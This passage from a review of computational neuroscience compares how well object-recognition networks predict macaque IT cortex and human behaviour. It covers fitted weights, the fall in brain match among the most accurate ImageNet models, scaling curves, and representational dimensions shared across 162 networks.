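Training and fitting together improved the match to IT much more than either did alone, probably because object recognition teaches a network useful features but not how much weight IT gives to each. The match also fell sharply near the output of most trained networks. Storrs and colleagues suggest that this is because the last layers are trained to pick one of 1,000 categories, a task that doesn't reward recording that a cat is more like a dog than like a truck. Other researchers found that these layers are also the most specialised for the trained categories, so both kinds of test suggest that the layers just below the output are the best source of general features.

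Before fitting, some designs matched IT clearly better than others. After fitting, they differed from one another no more than people do, and neither depth nor ImageNet accuracy predicted the score. Conwell and colleagues found a similar result with 224 networks. They suggest that fitted weights may be too flexible, because networks with quite different features got nearly the same scores. Han and colleagues had raised the same concern based on simulated recordings.

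This explains some of the disagreement over training. Networks trained on ecoset beat those trained on ImageNet by up to 17 points without fitted weights, and by about 2 points with them. A good fitted score is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021), which Bowers and colleagues used as evidence against the networks, found the same shortfall in higher visual areas for all 14 networks tested, whatever their design or training. Storrs and colleagues' fitted networks came close to the noise limit, but the data were noisy and the test had only 62 images, so it could have missed real differences.

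### Better recognition, worse models of the brain

In 2014, networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT better, and many neuroscientists expected progress in engineering to keep improving their models. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that this improvement has stopped. On Brain-Score, the public leaderboard, IT scores rose with ImageNet accuracy until networks reached about 70% accuracy and explained roughly half the neural variance, then fell.

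Linsley's group had reported a similar reversal in 2023, using recordings made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural images. They tested several hundred networks from a public library that covers a decade of computer vision; 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people, and four did better. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019 designed for phones. Among the less accurate networks, those that were more accurate or had more training data tended to match IT better. Among the more accurate ones, size, design and variety of training data all failed to explain the differences in how well they matched IT.

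Linsley and colleagues attribute this to the newest networks relying on different parts of the picture from people. In an online game called ClickMe, players highlighted the regions that best identify an object, and the researchers compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. A ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading images matched people best, capturing about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people much less well, often because they used backgrounds or even watermarks.

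The choice of loss function may also help explain the fall in IT scores. Every network in the library finished its training on ImageNet labels, and the loss functions that raise ImageNet scores while hurting transfer could hurt neural predictions in the same way. This remains a guess, because Linsley and colleagues' analysis of training methods didn't include the loss function. It is also open to doubt because researchers usually score each network by its best-fitting layer, which need not be one of the layers near the output that these loss functions affect.

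Gokce and Schrimpf avoided the problem of mixed training methods by training more than 600 networks themselves, with standard recipes for each family of designs. They varied the size of the networks and trained them on anything from one image per category to all of ImageNet or ecoset. They scored each network on recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, using fitted weights. They also compared its mistakes with primate behaviour, by fitting a classifier to its features on 2,160 labelled images and checking which objects it confused on 240 others. Both scores followed a curve of the same form, where $\tilde C$ is the amount of computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations:

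$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,\tilde C^{-0.06} \qquad S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,\tilde C^{-0.16}$$

The behavioural score climbs slowly towards a perfect match, while the neural one can never pass 0.48. Putting numbers in gives roughly the following:

| Operations used in training | Behavioural match | Neural match |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| $10^{20}$ | 0.47 | 0.44 |
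| $10^{23}$ | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The last row probably goes well beyond anything Gokce and Schrimpf trained, and they warn that the curves may not hold there, but the difference in shape is clear without it. Self-supervised ResNets showed the same split between behaviour and neurons. Convolutional networks matched the brain fairly well before any training, whereas transformers started low and needed far more images, but all designs reached about the same level. More images helped more than larger networks, and the best use of extra computation was to put most of it into data.

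Gokce and Schrimpf found that networks' resemblance to visual cortex levelled off, whereas Linsley and colleagues found that it fell. Because Gokce and Schrimpf used standard training recipes, their result suggests that size and data alone don't make networks worse models of the cortex. Something else about the most accurate networks, perhaps how engineers trained them to win on ImageNet, would have to explain the fall. The behavioural results are also compatible, because a network can confuse the same objects as people do while relying on different parts of the picture.

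The behavioural test fits a new readout on frozen features, much like the standard transfer test. Performance on it kept rising after the neural score had levelled off, so features that are better for recognising objects are not always a better model of visual cortex.

Linsley and colleagues raised the neural score again by training networks on ImageNet with an added penalty for using different parts of the picture than the ClickMe players did. This method, which they call harmonization, significantly improved the match with IT, but they don't report whether the resulting features transfer better.

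### What different networks have in common

If networks with very different training predict IT about equally well, they may have learned some of the same things. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for these shared features in 162 networks:

1. They ran 22,248 pictures through each network, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of everyday object, and took the features from the layer before the output.
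2. For each network, they calculated how similar its features were for every pair of pictures.
3. They broke each network's similarities down into 50 dimensions. Every picture $i$ gets a weight $w_{ik}$, zero or more, on each dimension $k$, chosen so that the similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$ is approximately $\sum_k w_{ik}\,w_{jk}$.
4. They paired up the dimensions of each two networks and scored each dimension by how well it matched its partners in the other 161, with 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one.

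The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Two runs of the analysis on a single network agree at about 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions are far from identical across networks. Online volunteers viewed the 64 pictures with the highest weights on a dimension and described what they had in common. Of the most widely shared dimensions, 80% grouped pictures by meaning, such as animals or food, or by both meaning and appearance. Only 4% made no sense to the volunteers, compared with 78% of the least shared dimensions.

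No single training choice explained which networks had more shared dimensions. Design, size and ImageNet accuracy didn't predict this, and networks trained on ImageNet-21K had no more than those trained on ImageNet-1K. Narrowly trained networks did seem to have fewer. The Taskonomy networks scored between 0.05 and 0.12, with those trained on semantic tasks highest, while the median for the whole set was 0.22. In a separate group of four self-supervised networks, the one trained only on faces scored about half as high as those trained on varied objects.

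The more widely a network's dimensions were shared, the better it predicted macaque IT, with a correlation of 0.74. Mahner and colleagues then split each network's dimensions into a more shared half and a less shared half. The more shared half better predicted both IT and which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out (42% against 37%, where guessing gives 33%). The shared dimensions' advantage isn't explained by their dominating the networks, since removing one changed a network's own similarities about as much as removing an unshared one.

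The cause could still lie in what people choose to photograph. Nearly all of these networks learned from pictures people collected, for tasks people find useful, and the test pictures showed everyday objects. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also found that further training to match human similarity judgements increased the share of common dimensions in eight of nine networks, and improved their predictions of IT.

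In an earlier human fMRI study, *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) found that reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. This seems to conflict with another finding from Bonner's group, that networks with more dimensions predict the cortex better, but the two studies used different measures. Representational similarity depends mainly on the few directions along which features vary most, whereas predictions made with fitted weights can also use many weaker ones.

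Mahner and colleagues didn't test whether these shared dimensions would be a good basis for new categories. The dimensions probably suit broad categories better than fine ones. In the most widely shared tenth of them, about 78% of the variation is between kinds of object, while in the least shared tenth about 71% is among pictures of the same kind. A readout that has to tell two finches apart needs the differences among birds, which the shared dimensions mostly leave out.
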